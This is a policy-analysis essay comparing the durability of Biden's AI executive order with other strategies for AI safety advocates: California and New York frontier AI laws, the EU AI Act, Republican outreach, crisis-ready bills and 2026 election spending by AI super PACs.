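Expected value also leaves out the risk of losing several measures at once. The company commitments, the order, AISI and, later, the national security memorandum all depended on the president's support. Suppose each had a 50 per cent chance of surviving. The chance of losing all four would be about 6 per cent if their fates were independent, but 50 per cent if one election decided them all.

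On average two measures survive in either case, so someone who only wants to maximise the expected total should be indifferent. But the difference matters if losing everything is more than four times as bad as losing one measure, which is plausible here. If the government had lost both the order and AISI, it would have had few people left who could test a frontier model, and rebuilding that ability would have taken time.

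AISI and the memorandum outlasted the order, but advocates could not have counted on that in 2024. A funder who looked at the whole field in January 2024 should have seen that one election threatened nearly everything the field had won, and funded work that did not depend on the result. Individual organisations had less reason to do so. Each could sensibly keep working with the officials it knew, even though the field as a whole was taking too large a risk.

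## Which other uses of the effort would have lasted longer?

The European Union's AI Act has already lasted longer than EO 14110, and California's frontier AI law is still in force more than a year after it was signed. No US president can revoke either law by signing an order. Critics of the executive route also propose working with Republicans, drafting bills for use after a crisis, and campaigning in elections. These efforts produce allies and opportunities, so their value depends on whether someone later uses them to pass laws.

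The chances in this table are rough judgements of how each option looked in 2023.

| Option | Cost | Chance of success | Strength | Record by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State law | A few lobbyists and a committed legislator | Good for disclosure rules, poor for a power to stop releases | Moderate | Laws in California and New York |
| European law | Staff in Brussels | Fairly good, because a law was already under negotiation | Fairly strong, but only for models offered in Europe | In force |
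| Work with Republicans | A few people's time at first | Uncertain | None directly | Friendly meetings in 2024, but no law |
| Bills for use after a crisis | About ten staff | Low in any one year | Potentially high | The main group closed before a crisis came |
| Election spending | $44.4 million in 2026 | Low, because few voters were thinking about AI | None directly | A friendlier Congress, for which the money deserves little clear credit |

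### California and New York

Advocates were pursuing state law while they worked with Biden's White House. In September 2023, about seven weeks before Biden signed EO 14110, California state senator Scott Wiener published the outline of a frontier AI bill. The full version, SB 1047, followed in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage.

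That last rule went well beyond the federal order. California's legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, when a smaller model used in a risky setting might do more harm.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but drops the ban on dangerous releases. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

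New York's RAISE Act became weaker in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who will have 72 hours to report an incident. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

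Newsom and Hochul, the Democratic governors of California and New York, would not accept a ban on dangerous releases. If advocates had shifted their efforts from the White House to the state capitals in 2023, they would therefore probably have won disclosure rules instead. Such rules replace part of what was lost when Biden's executive order was revoked in January 2025. California's SB 53 makes companies publish information that the order kept confidential, but it does not make them tell officials about a large training run in advance. The Progressive (2026) also published the complaint that both states' laws are designed for ongoing oversight and lack emergency procedures for a catastrophe.

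However, the Great American AI Act, the federal draft of June 2026, uses the same revenue threshold as SB 53 and a very similar definition of catastrophic risk. A state law can influence federal policy in this way even if Congress later replaces it.

### Can Washington block state laws?

Congress can override state AI laws all at once, and came close to doing so in 2025. The House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This kind of budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so Democrats could not have blocked it alone. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

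People outside the AI safety field deserve some of the credit. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht attributes the result to public opposition that reached senators through Steve Bannon and Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. He argues that senators believed this opposition was genuine and that the provision's supporters had no good answer to it.

Republican leaders then failed to attach a similar block to the defence bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened states that had such laws with the loss of some federal broadband money. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law. The administration needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it,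 and in March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress to override state AI laws.

Trump's order has the same weakness as Biden's, since the next president can revoke it. State laws are in a stronger position because their opponents need Congress to act, and the gridlock that stopped federal AI bills has protected California's SB 53.

Leicht warned in February 2025 that winning state laws would use up advocates' political capital. Opponents could blame the safety movement for every flaw in a broad state AI law, such as a clause that drove three start-ups out of business. He doubted that laws in places like Texas would affect the most dangerous systems, and suggested that advocates might even distance themselves from such bills.

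SB 53 mostly avoids the problem in his example, because its main duties fall on a few very large companies. It also applies in the state where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. But he was right that state laws would provoke a reaction. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the industry's political groups were spending heavily to replace state rules with a single national framework and to punish the legislators behind them.

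That reaction also gave advocates something to bargain with. Companies that face different rules in different states have a reason to accept a federal law, and the Great American AI Act offered that exchange. Without state laws, the industry would have had much less to gain from any federal bill.

### Law in Europe

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest surviving law on frontier models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act originally covered only AI systems built for specific purposes, and that lawmakers added a section on general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding duties on models with self-regulation. Lawmakers kept the duties, which have applied since August 2025.

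The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's EO 14110. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EO 14110 required companies to report their safety measures but set no standard for them.

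A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show by other means that it does. By contrast, a company that refused Biden's voluntary commitments would have had no underlying legal duty to meet.

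Lawmakers added models to the Act late, which left flaws in the text. LawAI points out that the definition of a "serious incident" was written for AI systems and never adapted to models. A developer could therefore dispute whether a failure inside its own laboratory counts. The Act also applies to models offered in Europe, so a company can stay outside it by delaying a European launch or keeping its most capable model for internal use.

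American advocates would have had limited influence over the EU AI Act, because European officials and legislators wrote it and had started years before Biden's executive order. Some groups, including the Future of Life Institute, did press for it to cover general-purpose models. More staff in Brussels might have led to a better definition of an incident, and would not have taken any advocates away from work on the White House.

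European law also has political risks. Leicht listed strict enforcement in Europe among the victories that could hurt advocates later, because American opponents could blame them for it. Vance had attacked European rules in Paris six days before that warning. Lawmakers can also reopen a statute, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, though not its rules for frontier models.

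### Earlier work with Republicans

AE Studio, a technology company that does AI alignment research, began pitching its ideas to Republicans in the months before the 2024 election. Its staff describe the attempt in *Making a conservative case for alignment*. They met representatives of the House AI task force, senior congressional staff and think tank researchers. They presented alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as a way to protect both American leadership and inherited values.

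They found it best to explain the technology before asking for anything. Policymakers took the danger seriously once they understood how little anyone knew about how models work internally, and how predictably models improved with scale. Examples of poor security at AI companies and of Chinese theft added urgency. Some policymakers then proposed measures themselves, including more money for AISI and a role for the Pentagon.

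The account is encouraging but weak evidence. It names none of the policymakers and mentions no vote or bill that changed as a result. The staff admit they were new to policy work. They were also promoting a very large public research programme that would include the unconventional approaches AE Studio works on, although they disclose this and say they hesitated over it at first.

Five Democrats and no Republicans had recently signed a letter asking OpenAI about its safety procedures, and the staff suspected that such a letter would have attracted signers from both parties six to eight months earlier. If so, outreach in 2023 would have met less resistance than outreach in the autumn of 2024.

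It would also have needed different messengers. In a 2024 AE Studio survey, fewer than 2 per cent of alignment researchers and effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do good by evidence and calculation) called themselves conservative. AE Studio's staff concluded that the field needed real conservatives to make the case, and that pretending to be conservative would not work.

Leicht objects that advocates cannot save the same proposals by presenting them in conservative terms. A congressional aide will notice if the head of "AI security" asks for the same limits that the head of "AI safety" wanted a year earlier. He thinks advocates have to give something up to win support from both parties, and he saw little discussion of which proposals from 2023 they would drop.

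This is a fair criticism of any attempt to persuade Republicans to support a licensing system. It applies less to the AISI bill, which had already dropped nearly everything they disliked and needed the support of only a few more Republican senators. Earlier outreach to those senators' offices would have taken very little effort. It might have failed with Cruz, but nobody could have known that without trying.

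### Bills kept ready for a crisis

Congress often passes major laws after disasters, when members want to act quickly and will consider ideas they had ignored. Jason Green-Lowe has said his group, the Center for AI Policy, planned around this by getting legislation ready, discussing it with congressional offices and waiting for a crisis. The group also asked Congress to pass the bill at once, but he was not especially optimistic that it would.

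The group's model bill, published in April 2024, would have created a federal agency to license the most dangerous AI systems, with emergency powers to stop them. It was far stronger than the order, the AISI bills or SB 53. No member of Congress introduced it, and the group ran out of money in 2025 and closed.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, about a year later. Days before, a contributor to The Progressive had complained that nobody was proposing legislation for when an AI crisis hits. The Center had written its draft two years earlier but no longer had staff to take it to congressional offices. Keeping two or three staff members would have cost a tiny fraction of what funders were spending on research.

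It is unclear how much they could have achieved. Members of Congress had new bills within about three months of the announcement, so a ready-made draft would have saved some time. None had passed by September, and by then the White House had already acted, using powers that did not need Congress.

There are also reasons to doubt that a useful crisis will come. Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that good safeguards could prevent small disasters without preventing a very large one, and that near misses rarely make the news. Investigators might discover AI's role in a cyberattack or an epidemic only after public attention had moved on. Or the first scandal might concern deepfakes or lost jobs, and Congress would then turn to other experts and pass other laws.

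Mythos partly contradicts this, because it was closer to a near miss than a disaster and still changed the administration's policy within weeks. But Leicht also predicted that a crisis in one area would lead only to improvements in that area. Trump's June 2026 order fits that prediction, since its threshold is purely about cyber.

Leicht recommends preparing better by getting quicker at detecting AI's role in a disaster and by building alliances with groups that frontier AI specialists have neglected, such as trade unions and AI ethicists. Both steps would make a ready-made bill more useful.

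### Election spending in 2026

Advocates and AI companies began spending large sums on federal elections only after the executive route had failed. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them.

Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a federal law that overrides state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Public First formed to oppose it and wants binding rules for frontier developers. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a non-profit related to Public First (WYSU, 2026), and the total later reached $40 million. Anthropic does not allow the non-profit to spend that money on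 elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

Estimates of total AI super PAC spending differ because trackers count different groups. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts the total at $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want stronger rules. The $44.4 million is about 90 times what the Center for AI Policy reported spending on lobbying. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker, which found $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

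The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First spent as much on this one seat as it later announced for its whole project among Republicans, even though the winner shared some of its aims.

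The spending may still have discouraged the industry. Sledge found that AI super PACs put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, and suggests that the New York fight led them to keep a lower profile. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

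| Group | Aim | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation and one federal law | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Binding rules, with support from both parties | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Make the AI industry's money a liability | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

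These results are less favourable to supporters of regulation than they look. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. Nine of the ten candidates whom Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance opposed were Republicans, and many might have lost without any AI-related spending. Gage also warns about the difficulty of separating the effect of the money from that of the Democratic wave. Success rates can also mislead when a group backs many favourites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

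In one poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more voters named the cost of living, government corruption and other issues, and they consider AI's effect on the results unclear.

### Will the new Congress pass anything?

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely. The morning after the vote, it looked as though Democrats might hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

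Advocates therefore still need Republicans, but their election spending gained them few. Of the Republicans Public First supported in the main contests, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. A Democratic advertisement had attacked him for supporting tax breaks for Meta.

Democrats may not agree on AI either. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) argue in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the party won without a shared policy and will face pressure to show voters results within two years. One of the new members of Congress is Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, so work on state legislation has contributed a federal legislator as well as a model for federal bills.

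### Polarisation and the problem of control

Public campaigns can make a subject partisan faster than private lobbying. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech from Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. In 2026, more than 130 Democratic campaigns ran messages about holding technology companies to account, at a cost of perhaps $60 million. Tech Oversight has reason to emphasise the change, because it campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep running these messages.

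Most of these advertisements linked the companies to the cost of living or to corruption under Trump, and some warned about AI's dangers. A Republican who watched them would have learned that criticism of AI companies comes from Democrats, the association that damaged AISI in 2024. AI safety groups did not run that whole campaign and could not have stopped it. Their money went to candidates of both parties, but that did little to offset such a large campaign.

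Leicht argues against a mass movement because he thinks advocates would lose control of it. Useful AI policies change with the technology, while large movements need simple, fixed demands. If advocates had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, he argues, its main demand would already be out of date. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and change their demands when the numbers stop falling, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of catastrophe. He expects causes with more popular appeal, such as jobs or the environment, to take over the movement.

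Local votes on data centres support his point. Voters opposed the centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, a clearer victory than any advocates have won on model testing. Blocking a data centre may slow the growth of computing power, which some advocates would welcome, but it does not make anyone test a model, and the company can try to build elsewhere.

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion among striking screenwriters, residents opposing data centres and researchers worried about superhuman AI. Coalitions are possible on general principles, and by April 2026 Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders, Ralph Nader and Glenn Beck had endorsed a declaration on keeping humans in charge. However, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that such allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

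Extremists could also discredit the rest of the movement. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public forum of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that organised politics would give angry people a better outlet, and notes that decades of climate campaigning have led to less violence than one might expect from such alarming messages.

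The same article quotes Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First, who says that Congress will deal with AI in any case and that organised constituencies will decide how. On this view, if advocates stay out of public politics, the subject becomes contentious anyway and other people define it. Events in 2026 support McCoy on that point, since AI became an election issue mainly through electricity bills, data centres and jobs. They also support Leicht on who would be in control.

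### Which combinations were possible in 2023?

Few critics think advocates should have abandoned the White House for just one of these options. Green-Lowe would move staff from research to advocacy and insist on sponsors from both parties. Leicht wanted more effort on funding and codifying AISI. In February 2025 he also called for a more varied set of safety organisations, which could take more risks and be harder to discredit together. He recommends narrow groups rather than a mass movement, and cites Encode, a youth organisation that made progress on AI safety partly by working against sexual images of children. McCoy and others prefer a broad coalition. Defenders of the executive route usually describe the order as a first step towards legislation, which also implies more than one kind of work.

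Advocates could have added four of these things in 2023 without weakening their work on the executive order. The easiest was outreach to Republicans by people Republicans trusted. The work on the order depended on a few officials and RAND researchers, most of whom would have been the wrong people for this outreach. The outreach could have begun before Trump promised to repeal the order, and it would have helped the AISI bill a year later.

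Other people were already working on state legislation. The realistic improvement would have been to offer California a disclosure bill in 2024 as a second choice alongside SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53, a disclosure bill, in 2025, which suggests he might have signed a similar one a year earlier. That law could then have taken effect in January 2025, when Biden's reporting requirement ended, instead of a year later. But an easier alternative would have given legislators an excuse to drop SB 1047, and its supporters did not know in early 2024 that it would fail.

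A small team could also have kept emergency legislation ready, as the Center for AI Policy did until its money ran out. A few more specialists in Brussels could have worked on the text of the AI Act before lawmakers settled it in December 2023. Both depended more on steady funding than on access to the president.

Election spending on the scale of 2026 was much less realistic. Charities cannot legally support candidates, so advocates would have needed new organisations and donors willing to give without a tax deduction. Voters were not yet angry about data centres, and no industry super PAC was scaring candidates away from AI regulation. Curi reports that donors in 2026 gave mainly because they feared such a group would silence politicians, a motive that hardly existed three years earlier.
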